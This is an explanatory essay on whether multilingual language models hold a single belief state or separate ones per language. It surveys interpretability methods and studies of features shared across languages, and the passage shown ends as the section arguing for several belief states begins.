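# Shared and language-specific representations in multilingual models: evidence for one belief state or several

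## What the question is and how model internals are studied

A multilingual language model is a neural network that learns, from text in many languages, to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and the same model replies in English to an English user and in French to a French one. People often say that such a system "knows" or "thinks" something. Philosophers call this belief ascription: saying, on the evidence of a system's behaviour, internal states or both, that it believes a given claim. A system's belief state is the whole set of claims it takes to be true at one time, available together to guide what it says and does. Beliefs are harder to ascribe to a multilingual model because its answer to a question can depend on the language of the question. It is then unclear whether the model has one belief state, several, or none that is determinate.

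Arora, Merugu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Representations in Multilingual LLMs*, asked Claude v2, an Anthropic model from 2023, for the cricketer Kieron Pollard's highest score in a T20 international, a match in cricket's short format. The model answered "75 runs" when asked in English and "119" when asked in French. A player has only one highest score, so at most one of these figures is right. Arora and colleagues counted such conflicts but did not check which answers were correct.

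The model is old and the subject is minor, but the case is not unusual. Claude v2 gave conflicting English and French answers to about 22 percent of 88,334 factual questions, as judged by another model. The problem persists in newer models. On the everyday-knowledge benchmark in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), which includes French, several models with more than 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) still varied noticeably from one language to another.

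### From an answer to a belief

Between "it answered 119" and "it believes that the score is 119" lie several assumptions, and any of them can fail.

The answer might be due to chance. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next word, and the software around it picks one. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the pick. Arora and colleagues set it to zero, which makes the software take the most probable word every time, so repeating the French question should produce the same 119. But always taking the most probable word can hide a near tie. Suppose that the model gives "75" a probability of 30 percent and "119" a probability of 28 percent when asked in English, and the reverse when asked in French. The two answers would then contradict each other even though the probabilities hardly differ. For this reason, Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering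 for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, sampled ten answers to each question at each of two temperatures above zero, with varied wording, and compared the whole spread of answers between languages.

Even a stable spread of probability over possible outputs is not a degree of belief. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) report Keeling and Street's argument that no one has a good way to infer confidence in a claim from the probability of some symbols. For example, a model may divide its probability among "75", "seventy-five" and "Pollard's", each of which can begin the same answer.

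The two answers also have to contradict each other. Arora and colleagues did not count a pair as conflicting if the answers merely differed or if one was uninformative. Many questions have more than one right answer. In Manev's example, a public figure has dual citizenship, so a model that names one country in English and the other in French has not contradicted itself.

The questions must also mean the same thing in each language. Arora and colleagues used a commercial translation system, and one of its French translations most naturally asks who beat the tennis player Justine Henin in a final, while the English asks whom Henin beat. Different answers to those two questions would not be evidence of different beliefs. The Pollard question appears to have been translated accurately.

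A person who answers "119" normally vouches for the figure, but a model may not. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven current models in twelve languages who invented the radio, the telephone and other things with rival claimants. They claim only that a model produces a name, not that it endorses the name, and they allow that the whole pattern may only reflect which words occur together in each language's training text. The 119 could also come from such word patterns, or it could be a guess. Claude v2 gave four different figures (75, 119, 56 and 104) across the six languages in which Arora and colleagues asked about Pollard, which looks more like guesswork than a settled but mistaken opinion.

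Finally, a belief also affects a person's other answers and expectations, which one reply to one question doesn't reveal. Someone who believes that Pollard's best score in T20 internationals is 119 will also say that he has made a hundred in one, and will be surprised by a record book that puts his best at 75.

If the clash survives all these checks, three interpretations remain. The model may have one belief state, in which the score is 75, and have made an error while producing the French reply, much as a person misspeaks. Or it may have several belief states, which philosophers call fragments of a single believer, so that it takes the score to be 75 when it works in English and 119 when it works in French. Or it may have no determinate belief, because nothing about the model makes "it believes 75", "it believes 119" or "it believes each in its own language" the correct description.

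The last verdict is different from ignorance. A person who has never heard of Pollard has a determinate state of mind about his scores, namely no opinion. If Claude v2 was guessing, it may likewise have had one belief state that included no opinion about them.

### Two views of belief

Representationalism is the view that to believe a claim is to have an internal state that carries its content and that the system uses as true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) write that in a language model this would involve a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses the tag to work out what to output. On this view, each verdict on the Pollard case is a claim about the inside of the model. Either the model has one such state and a fault occurs later in processing, or it has two and the language of the question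 selects between them, or it has no state that qualifies. The model's replies are effects of what happens inside it, so they can suggest a verdict, but for a representationalist, good enough evidence from inside the model would override them.

Dispositionalism is the view that to believe a claim is to be disposed to speak, infer and act as if it were true, whatever is happening inside the believer. Herrmann and Levinstein, who favour looking inside, concede that many accounts of belief require no internal representation of truth. Decision theorists reconstruct a person's beliefs from her choices, and philosophers in the tradition of Donald Davidson reconstruct them from what she says and does. For a dispositionalist, the answers 75 and 119 are part of the pattern of behaviour that the belief consists in, not symptoms of something further. On this view, internal evidence can help predict what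 the model would answer in untested conditions, but it cannot outweigh behavioural evidence. Suppose researchers found a single clear state for 75 inside the model, but the model answered 119 in French under every wording, drew inferences from 119 and acted on it. A representationalist could call the French behaviour a malfunction, but a dispositionalist would say that behaving this way is what it means to believe 119 in French.

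Herrmann and Levinstein's reason for looking inside models is partly practical. An experimenter can pay people for accurate forecasts, which gives them a motive to report what they really think, but paying a model doesn't work. However, the experimenter can read every number in the model, change any of them, and run it again from exactly the same starting point. Herrmann and Levinstein also complained that models show too little behaviour to study, which was a fairer complaint in 2024 than it is now. Millière and Buckner discuss systems that link models to tools and memory and that pursue goals over several steps.

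### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Most language models are transformers. To process the English question about Pollard, the software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for each token. These lists then pass through a stack of layers (48 in the model that Manev steered).

Each layer does two things. An attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the list at "score" can take in something from "highest". A small feed-forward network then reworks the list at each position separately. Both steps add their result to what was already there. If $h^{(\ell)}$ is the list at one position after layer $\ell$, then

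$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}.$$

An activation $h^{(\ell)}$ is the list of numbers a model computes at layer $\ell$ and a given word position while it processes a text.

Only the activation at the last position, after the last layer $L$, fixes the prediction. Whatever the model has to offer about Pollard must have reached that place by then. The model multiplies this activation by a large table, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields one score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

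$$z = W_U\,h^{(L)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. As $T$ falls towards zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

The model processes the French question with the same weights, the fixed numbers set by training, but in a separate run that carries nothing over from the English conversation. The two runs therefore use the same weights but share no activations. A "shared" state between the two languages can mean that the weights store something once and both runs use it, or that the two runs produce activations that are alike in some respect that matters. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained networks, provides ways to define this similarity precisely.

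### Reading activations

Several thousand raw numbers tell a human reader nothing. Researchers usually assume that an activation is a sum of simpler parts. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a recognisable property, and the dot product $h \cdot d$ of an activation with the direction $d$ gives a measure of how strongly the property is present. In the two Pollard runs one might hope to find features for cricket, for Pollard himself and for the idea of a maximum, and a feature for being in French that is active in one run only. (Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, use the word more widely, for interpretable properties of single neurons and attention heads too.)

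Nobody has a ready-made list of these directions. A sparse autoencoder is one way to get it: a small network that researchers train to break activations into many features of which few are active at a time. In its standard form it turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e)$, where ReLU sets every negative entry to zero, and then tries to rebuild the original as $\hat h = W_d f + b_d$. Training makes the quantity

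$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

as small as possible. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features at once, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Each column of $W_d$ is then the direction of one feature. Applied to the two Pollard runs, the autoencoder would yield two fairly short lists of active features that a researcher can compare line by line.

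People or other models label each feature afterwards by looking at texts on which it is active, and a label such as "highest score" may fit those texts and no others. The reconstruction is also imperfect, so whatever leads the model to favour 75 or 119 could lie in the part that the autoencoder lost.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property the researcher has already chosen, such as language or truth, from a model's activations. A typical probe takes only an activation $h$ as input, not the sentence itself, and computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ on examples with known labels. For the Pollard case, a researcher would run many true and false statements about sports records through the model, save the activations at some layer, and train the probe to tell the true statements from the false ones. If the two groups separate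 along one direction, that is a truth direction. The researcher can then run the French sentence that puts Pollard's best at 119 through the model and check whether the probe classifies its activation as true or false.

The logit lens converts a model's intermediate activations into scores for each token in the output vocabulary, and it needs no training. It takes the activation at the last position after, say, layer 20, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix as if layer 20 were the final layer. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, compare it to a print statement, which programmers insert to see a program's intermediate values. On the French run, a researcher would note how high "75" and "119" rank among all tokens at each layer. If "75" led in the middle layers and "119" overtook it near the end, the problem would seem to arise late. If "75" never rose in rank, the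 problem would seem to arise earlier.

The Pollard question shows a limit of the lens, because digits look the same in English and French. A "75" in the middle of the French run does not show whether the model is working in English at that point. Testing that requires an answer that is a different word in each language, such as *Buddhism* or *bouddhisme* for the main religion of Thailand, a fact in Lu and colleagues' dataset. The lens also forces every activation into the vocabulary, even where an intermediate layer has its own format, so a muddled reading at layer 10 does not prove that layer 10 is muddled.

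### Changing activations

Autoencoders, probes and the logit lens do not change the model. Other methods intervene in it, often to find a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out one step or task. In the Pollard case, a circuit might be the attention heads that bring "Pollard" and "score" to the last position and the feed-forward layers that supply a number there.

In ablation, the researcher switches off a component by replacing its output with zero, or with its average over many texts, and runs the question again. If switching off a group of neurons changed the score given in French from 119 to 75 and the French stayed fluent, those neurons would have helped produce the score. If the French became incoherent, the researcher would learn that the neurons are needed for French, but little about the score.

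Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. For example, a researcher runs the English question and saves the activation at the last position after layer 20. They then run the French question, overwrite its activation at the same place with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish. They compare $\log p(75) - \log p(119)$ with its value in the untouched French run, and repeat this for every layer. The middle layers are the informative ones, because a copy made after the last layer must reproduce the English prediction, since nothing else feeds the output, and a copy made at the very start carries little more than a question mark.

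A patch may transfer language along with content. For example, the patched French run might continue with "75 runs" in English, taking on both the figure and the language. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) measures the two separately in a gentler version of the experiment. It blends activations from French and English prompts in varying proportions, then records how often the model names the right city and, separately, which language it names it in.

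Researchers can also add to a model's activations instead of copying them. Lu and colleagues average the activations over prompts that ask for a translation, subtract the average over prompts that ask for a fact, and add the difference to a new run. Subtracting the average for English questions from the average for French questions would similarly give a rough vector for "in French". Adding this vector to the English Pollard run might change the language of the reply, the figure, or both.

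### Similarity, decodability and causal effect

These methods yield evidence of three kinds, and they differ a good deal in what they license.

Similarity is the weakest evidence. The usual measure is the cosine between two activations, $\cos(a,b) = a \cdot b / (\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert)$, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A high value for the English and French Pollard questions shows that the two runs' activations point in roughly the same direction at that layer, but not why. As controls, Wang and colleagues compare the capital of Canada in one language with the capital of Canada in another, then with the capital of Spain, then with the official language of Spain. The similarity reflects the particular fact only where the matching fact scores clearly higher than the capital of another country. They also found that one of their models handles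 the colon at the end of every prompt as a separate token, and for most language pairs this alone made the early layers look alike.

Even with controls, cosine similarity cannot establish whether two activations have the same content. If their cosine is 0.95, they may seem nearly identical, but each still has a component perpendicular to the other that is about 31 percent of its length (the square root of $1 - 0.95^2$). That component could easily encode a difference between 75 and 119. A low cosine doesn't prove that the content differs either, because features specific to English and French may account for all of the dissimilarity.

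If a probe can predict a property from activations it was not trained on, those activations carry information about that property. A probe trained on English statements that also classifies French ones correctly would show that the information has a similar layout in both languages, which cosine similarity cannot establish. But the model may not use that information. Millière and Buckner distinguish an information condition on representation, which probes can test, from a use condition, which requires that the state also guide later processing and behaviour. Probes cannot test the use condition. It can also be unclear which property a probe has found. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that on any usable set of statements, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. A probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the information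 may be in a form too complicated for a simple classifier.

Intervening on a state gives evidence about whether the model uses it. If a researcher changes the state and the answer changes in the way the state's supposed content predicts, the model was relying on that state, or at least can be made to. Millière and Buckner describe a test that combines a probe with an intervention, and it fits the Pollard case well. Suppose a reliable probe can read the score from the activations of the French run. If the probe reads 119, and shifting the activation towards 75 makes the model answer 75, then the model represented the wrong score and this caused the wrong answer. If the probe reads 75 but the model answers 119, the error arose somewhere after the point where the probe reads the activations.

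A strong enough intervention can force an output through a process the model never uses on its own. Searching many settings can also find one that works by chance. Manev tried 720 combinations of layer and strength (48 layers, 15 strengths) and then tested the best ones on new questions, which guards against a chance fit but doesn't show that the model ordinarily works that way.

A causal role alone does not make a state a representation, because a representation must also be capable of being wrong. Millière and Buckner hold that one needs a theory of what a state is for, usually drawn from the training that produced it, before one can say that a state in the French run misrepresents Pollard's score. A patching experiment can locate the state that produces the 119, but calling that state false requires such a theory, and calling it a belief requires further tests.

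## The case for one belief state: features shared across languages

On the simplest account of a multilingual model, the early layers turn a question into a form that belongs to no particular language, the middle layers work out an answer in that form, and the last layers put the answer into the language of the conversation. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) finds this three-stage picture in several recent studies of model internals. If it is right, the natural candidate for a belief state is whatever the model has stored for use in the shared middle layers. The model would then have one belief state, and a French answer that contradicts the English one would come from a mistake in converting the question into the shared form or converting the answer back into language.

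On this account, the English and French questions about Pollard activate the same features, for Pollard, T20 internationals and a maximum, and one association in the weights connects these features to a figure. Claude v2 could then have gone wrong in French in two ways. It could have made an error of access, where the French wording activated the features too weakly to retrieve the figure and the model produced a plausible guess. Or it could have made an error of expression, where the figure was available in the middle layers but a competing answer overtook it near the end. An error of access fits better, because the last layers only had to write digits, which need no translation, and the model's scattered figures looked like guesses.

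The experiments that best support one belief state come from researchers who make a weaker claim. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic asks whether a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" run in parallel or whether there is a cross-lingual core, and concludes that Claude sometimes thinks in a conceptual space shared between languages. Anthropic says this suggests a universal "language of thought", a philosophers' term for an inner code in which thinking takes place, and adds that Claude may be able to learn something in one language and apply it in another. These claims are about concepts and knowledge, and Anthropic does not say that Claude has a single set of beliefs. Körner and colleagues likewise claim only a shared space of concepts. Inferring one belief state from these findings takes a further, nontrivial step, because two people who think in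 the same code can still disagree.

A representationalist might defend that step by arguing that if the middle layers represent "Pollard's highest score" the same way in every language, then a figure attached to that representation is attached for every language at once. A separate opinion in French would require a second attachment that works only in French, and storing each fact twice would waste capacity. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that a model needs fewer parameters for one shared plural feature than for a separate one in each language. The strength of this argument depends on the evidence that middle-layer states for the same content are alike across languages and that the model uses them.

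### English in the middle of Llama 2

The best-known early evidence came from the logit lens, which *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied to Llama 2. According to *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026), the model's intermediate layers predicted the English word before the word in the target language.

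Harrasse and colleagues take this and the results in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* to suggest that such models translate a question into English, reason in English and translate the answer back. But the lens expresses every state as a word from the vocabulary, so even a concept that belongs to no language would appear as a word, probably an English one if the model was trained mostly on English. Brinkmann and colleagues lean towards this second reading. They propose that the model's common language consists of concepts rather than English words, though they grant that these concepts are probably biased towards English.

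Either reading would fit the view that a model has one belief state, since on both, a French question and its English equivalent lead to the same internal representation. The evidence is weak, though, because it concerns only what a middle-layer state resembles.

### One circuit for the opposite of "small"

Anthropic's researchers intervened as well as observed. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model whose size the company has not published, the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese, asking for the opposite of "small". To follow the computation they used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses features to reproduce what the feed-forward networks do. If $h_\ell$ is the input to the feed-forward network at layer $\ell$, the transcoder computes

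$$z_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}} h_\ell + b^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat m_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W^{\ell \to \ell'}_{\text{dec}} z_\ell + b^{\ell'}_{\text{dec}},$$

where $z_\ell$ lists how active each feature is at layer $\ell$, and $\hat m_{\ell'}$ approximates the output of the feed-forward network at layer $\ell'$. A feature at one layer can thus contribute to every later layer, and a researcher can draw a map, called an attribution graph, of how features raise or lower one another on the way to the predicted word.

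The three graphs had the same outline. Features for smallness and for oppositeness became active and led to features for largeness. Other features tracked the language in parallel, using cues such as an opening quotation mark in a French text, and led the last layers to produce the word in English, French or Chinese. Of the 27 features that the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in the simplified graph for every language. The three prompts therefore activate mostly the same features, but the most influential ones vary more between languages.

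The interventions are the better evidence. The researchers suppressed the "antonym" features and switched on "synonym" features taken from an English prompt. Claude then produced a synonym of "small", in French for the French prompt and in Chinese for the Chinese one. In another experiment, they replaced the size features at the word "small", *petit* or its Chinese equivalent with heat features from an English prompt about "hot". The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. When they swapped the features that track the language, the answer changed language but kept its meaning. If the model processed opposites separately in French, features from an English prompt should not work this easily there.

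For the synonym swap, the researchers set the new features to six times their natural strength, and the swap began to work at about four times. An intervention that strong may not resemble anything the model does by itself. But the threshold was about the same in all three languages, as one would expect if the languages share a mechanism.

To find out how general the sharing is, the same team ran paragraphs on many topics through the model, along with their French and Chinese translations. For each pair of texts, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either at each layer, and compared this ratio with that of unrelated paragraphs. Features at the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to one language, and those in the middle were much less so. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku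 as in a smaller model, and the difference was especially clear for languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

The experiments found a common mechanism only in a case where the languages agree, since Claude gave matching answers to the three prompts. The researchers did not trace a question that Claude answers differently in English and French, and it could still process the languages separately in such cases. The features also represent what a text is about, not whether the model marks a claim as true, which researchers look for in truth directions. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. In this example, the step from "small" and "opposite" to "large" seems to run partly through changes in attention, which the graphs leave out.

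### The same grammar features in many languages

The evidence so far covers only three languages and one relation between words, that of opposites. Brinkmann and colleagues studied grammatical number, gender, tense and similar properties in 23 languages. They used two models from 2024 with about 8 billion parameters each: Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained mainly on English, and Aya-23-8B, whose developers built it for those 23 languages.

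For each language and property, they trained a probe on activations from the middle layer. They then estimated which 32 sparse-autoencoder features most influenced the probe's output and compared these lists across languages. For the same property, the lists overlapped by up to 50 percent (features on both lists divided by features on either), which means two lists of 32 had about 21 features in common. One feature ranked among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Different grammatical properties shared on average only 13.9 percent of their multilingual features, so the overlap between languages is not just due to a few features that are active on everything. The two models gave broadly similar results, which suggests that shared features require neither heavy English training nor a deliberately multilingual design.

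Brinkmann and colleagues then switched off every feature on at least two languages' lists. The probes' average performance on Llama fell to 61 percent, close to chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it almost as much, to 64 percent.

That result is about the probes and doesn't show that the model itself uses the shared features. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also used these features to change the grammar of the model's translations, which is better evidence that the model relies on them. The autoencoders are another possible source of bias, because they learned their features from mostly English text and may have missed some that serve only other languages. The researchers checked that the autoencoders also reconstruct activations from other languages well, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it.

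Grammatical number is not a belief, so the finding supports the case for one belief state indirectly. It indicates that training merges the representations of features that languages have in common, even when their words look nothing alike.

### Carrying a concept into another language

Nouns for ordinary things are closer to what beliefs are about. In 2025 Dumas and colleagues devised an experiment to test whether a model represents such a noun independently of language, and Körner and colleagues applied it to a larger set of words.

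In their illustration, the model first reads a few Spanish words with English translations and then *molino*, Spanish for "mill", with the translation left blank. The researchers save the activations at the end of *molino*, from a chosen layer upwards. They repeat this with other language pairs, such as Polish to Russian, and take the average:

$$\bar h^{(\ell)}_{\text{mill}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b)\in S} h^{(\ell)}_{a \to b}(\text{mill}),$$

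where $S$ is the set of language pairs and $a \to b$ means translation from language $a$ into language $b$. The average keeps what the runs have in common and weakens what is peculiar to Spanish or Polish. The model then gets a different task, to translate the Estonian word *seelik*, "skirt", into French. While it processes *seelik*, the researchers overwrite its activations with the average. If the model now writes *moulin*, the French for "mill", the patch has changed the concept and left the output language alone. Representations of "mill" tied to particular languages could not do this, because no French went into the average.

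Körner and colleagues ran the test on EuroLLM-1.7B, a 2024 model with 1.7 billion parameters, using 256 pairs of nouns with human translations. The output languages were English, Russian and Chinese. In the main condition, they averaged the states from up to 42 language pairs, leaving out English and both languages of the task. With this average patched in, the model produced the intended word on most tasks about as often as when they simply asked it to translate that word, or more often.

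Native speakers also inspected the outputs, and some of the apparent improvement turned out to be a change in which meaning the model selected rather than a gain in skill. The French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without the patch, the model might write "avocado" where the correct answer in the dataset was "attorney". With the patch, it shifted to "attorney", presumably because most of the other languages have separate words for the two meanings and the average contained only the lawyer. This is an example of an error of access, since the model had both concepts but the French word led it to the one that didn't match the dataset. Wrong outputs under patching were also more often near misses than nonsense, for instance "dress" for "skirt".

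One control suggested to the researchers that some information from the original prompt survives the patch. When they took the patch from the same language pair as the task, accuracy was no better than without a patch and sometimes worse. The evidence is also limited to nouns and single words, and it comes mainly from one small model, although some further tests on Apertus 8B (2025) and OLMo 2 7B (2024) gave similar results. Translation may also be the most favourable task for the hypothesis, because it requires the model to connect two languages, which answering a factual question in French does not obviously require.

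Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, tested whether shared representations extend beyond human languages. They expressed 18 patterns of reasoning, such as modus ponens and finding a greatest common divisor, in English, Chinese and French prose, Python code, mathematical notation and structured steps. They used five models from 2019 to 2024, with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters. A classifier trained on one form recognised the pattern in another form 33 to 60 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing. Yuan and Su also isolated ten directions, in activations of 1,600 to 4,096 dimensions, that separate the patterns but barely distinguish the forms. Replacing an activation's components along those directions with components from the same pattern in another form preserved 90 to 96 percent of the model's ten most likely next tokens, while replacing the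 whole activation preserved 44 to 56 percent.

Yuan and Su report that removing the ten directions disrupts the output, so the model depends on them to some extent. This makes it less likely that swapping them left the output alone only because the swap changed so little. However, the pattern of similarities between activations correlated more strongly with surface form (0.43 to 0.53) than with the reasoning pattern (0.10 to 0.20). If activations in the middle of a French run still carry a good deal that marks them as French, it is too simple to say that language matters only near the input and output. A defender of one belief state can accept this, so long as the part that determines the answer is shared.

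### Whether sharing needs English

Harrasse and colleagues trained their own models to test whether the shared space is simply a representation of English. If it is, a model that has never read English should lack one. Their main models have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and learned from English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the text. Another model learned from equal parts of the other four languages and no English.

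They gave every transcoder feature a score for how evenly its activity is spread over languages. If $p_l(f)$ is the share of the sequences activating feature $f$ that are in language $l$, the score is the entropy

$$H(f) = -\sum_{l} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f),$$

rescaled to run from 0, for a feature that only one language activates, to 1, for a feature that all languages activate equally. In the 12-layer models the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever the share of English. The model without English showed the same curve, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. Llama-3.2-1B, a 2024 model from Meta with about a billion parameters, also fitted the pattern. A smaller set of models with 4 layers and 68.5 million parameters did not, which may mean that a model needs a certain depth before a shared middle can form.

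A high score doesn't prove that a feature has the same content in every language; a feature for commas, for example, would score close to 1. Harrasse and colleagues therefore also drew attribution graphs for particular sentences, such as one that lists the seasons and stops before the word that sums them up. The middle layers again contained clusters of features shared by several languages, though the circuits for determiners (words like "the") were largely specific to one language.

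Sharing also begins early in training. Körner and colleagues repeated their patching test on 26 training snapshots of EuroLLM and found concepts that transfer between languages near the start. They see little sign that concept spaces for single languages form well before the shared one. This matters for the argument about belief because a model that first learned facts separately in French and English and merged them later might leave some unmerged. The snapshots give no particular reason to expect this, at least for common nouns in a small model.

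### Why other languages do worse

Anyone who says that conflicting answers are errors needs to explain why there are so many and why they are more common outside English. Harrasse and colleagues have an explanation for small models. They trained copies of a multilingual model further on Arabic, Chinese or German and looked at which features changed most, reasoning that these had limited the model's performance in that language. The largest changes were in the last layers, where features that raise the probability of words in that language became stronger.

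Harrasse and colleagues also found a problem with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It often splits Arabic words into small fragments, even though they had built it from equal amounts of each language. The model's first few layers then have to reassemble the words before processing their meaning. In more than 40 example circuits, strengthening the features that further training had changed could help the model retrieve the right answer. They conclude that performance gaps come more from tokenization and weak activations in later layers than from missing multilingual circuits.

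This is close to what the one-state position predicts: the model has trouble getting input into the shared middle layers and producing output from them. The fit is imperfect, though, because Harrasse and colleagues also mention weak clusters in the middle layers themselves. Their experiments also concern cases in which a model does well in English and fails in other languages, which is different from consistently giving one answer in English and a contradictory one in French. Finding out what happens when a model recalls a fact in one language but not in another requires evidence from larger models and real factual questions.

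### A hub that leans towards English

English has a special position in several of these models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features for largeness often act more directly on the English words "large" and "big" than on their counterparts in other languages, which depend more on additional features for saying a particular word in a particular language. Anthropic's researchers describe this as a multilingual representation with English as the default output. Harrasse and colleagues find that their models need fewer of the very frequent language features to produce English than to produce other languages.

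Harrasse and colleagues also report that features specific to other languages overlap with English-specific features by 77 percent when English is 20 percent of the training text, and by 84 percent when it is 90 percent. These figures are hard to interpret. They define a frequent feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language, so a feature could be specific to two languages only if its sequences were split exactly evenly between them. The reported overlaps must come from some other calculation, so the rising trend is weak evidence that more English training text makes the representations of other languages more like those of English.

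Like the model that had no English, a comparison in Körner and colleagues' patching experiment points away from an English core. They tried patches from a task in which EuroLLM only copied English words, expecting these to work especially well because English dominates the training data. Early in training, these patches did work best when the output was English. When the output was Chinese or Russian, averages taken from other languages worked as well or better.

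Even a strong lean toward English would not give the model a second belief state. Someone who thinks mostly in English and speaks French with effort still has one set of opinions. The lean would make the English answer stronger evidence of what the model believes, because the model would express its beliefs best in English, so 75 would be a better guide than 119 to what Claude v2 took Pollard's score to be.

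If most of the training text is English, the shared belief state is likely to contain the associations that English texts repeat. Where countries credit different people, as with the invention of the radio, the model would then hold the view most common in English and express it in other languages too. This bias would be a reason for concern about what such models tell people, but it would be consistent with a single belief state.

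The same reasoning makes this position testable. If every answer came from one English-leaning state, answers in other languages should match the English one apart from fairly haphazard errors. A model that regularly named the local claimant in each language would be hard for this position to explain. An error in reading the question or producing the answer can lead to a wrong name, but there is no obvious reason for it to lead repeatedly to the locally favoured one. The defender would have to say that the single state contains something like "Russian sources credit one man and Italian sources another", and that the language of the question determines which name the model reports.

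### How much depends on training

In October 2026, Specht, Krey and colleagues, in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, compared English and Mandarin in five models and found very different amounts of sharing. They did not assume that concepts are directions. They grouped activations that lie close together into clusters, which can have curved shapes, and treated each cluster as a concept. A sentence then has a distribution over clusters, $p_c$, and the overlap between an English sentence and a Mandarin one is

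$$\sum_c \min\left(p^{\text{en}}_c,\, p^{\text{zh}}_c\right),$$

which is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no cluster in common. Specht and colleagues computed this for 5,000 pairs of translations, then shuffled the Mandarin sentences and computed it again. Only the excess of real pairs over shuffled ones indicates shared content, since any two sentences have some things in common, such as punctuation.

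| Model (release, parameters) | Overlap with translation | Overlap with shuffled sentence | Average excess | Highest excess in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019, 0.1 billion) | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.0009 | 0.0039 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024, 8 billion) | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.0242 | 0.0980 |
| Qwen3 (2025, 4 billion) | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.0487 | 0.1187 |
| Qwen3 (2025, 8 billion) | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.0430 | 0.1012 |
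| Qwen3 (2025, 32 billion) | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.0392 | 0.0817 |

GPT-2, which learned almost entirely from English, shares almost no features across languages. Sharing is greater in Llama and greatest in the Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Specht and colleagues conclude that sharing between distant languages depends on training and is not a universal property of language models.

GPT-2 is weak evidence against the one-state position, because a model that never learned Mandarin has no Mandarin beliefs to merge. The modest figures for the other models are a bigger problem for it. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, a sentence overlaps with its translation by about a quarter and with a random sentence by about a fifth. The highest values also come in fairly early layers (the third layer in Llama, counting from one), whereas the three-stage picture predicts them in the middle.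 Some of this may be due to the method, which leaves more than half of all tokens outside any cluster. The positive results are also uncertain, because much of the excess overlap came from clusters without a label, and Specht and colleagues suggest that shared punctuation and sentence structure may account for some of the rest.

Within a single model, languages also differ in how well they connect to the shared space. Körner and colleagues found that EuroLLM largely failed to translate Welsh and Swahili, which its training data did not include, and that it did better on languages with more training text. In the last tenth of training, the developers added texts aligned across several languages, whereas earlier aligned texts had mostly paired each language with English. Translation then improved, especially for languages with less data, such as Estonian and Finnish. Poor connection limits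 how much a single belief state can explain, because the model's answers in a poorly connected language may depend little on that state, but it is not evidence of a second one.

Whether larger models share more is unsettled. Anthropic found more sharing in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, and Yuan and Su found that the signal for reasoning patterns generally strengthened with size, though it was highest in a 7-billion-parameter model, not the 8-billion one. Among the Qwen models in the table, the average excess falls slightly as size increases. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) offers a hypothesis that runs against Anthropic's finding. It proposes that large models have more language-specific neurons, so they may rely more on separate regions for each language and less on the shared space, which may make their answers inconsistent. If that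 is correct, the conflicts are systematic rather than minor exceptions to a shared core, and scale could make them worse.

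## The case for several belief states: processing specific to a language

The English and French runs of the Pollard question share weights but no activations. If some of those weights supply "75" in English and different ones supply "119" in French, the two answers have no common source. If a company put an English-only model and a French-only model behind a single chat window, nobody would assume that their replies came from one belief state. A defender of several belief states would argue that storing both sets of weights in one file makes no difference.

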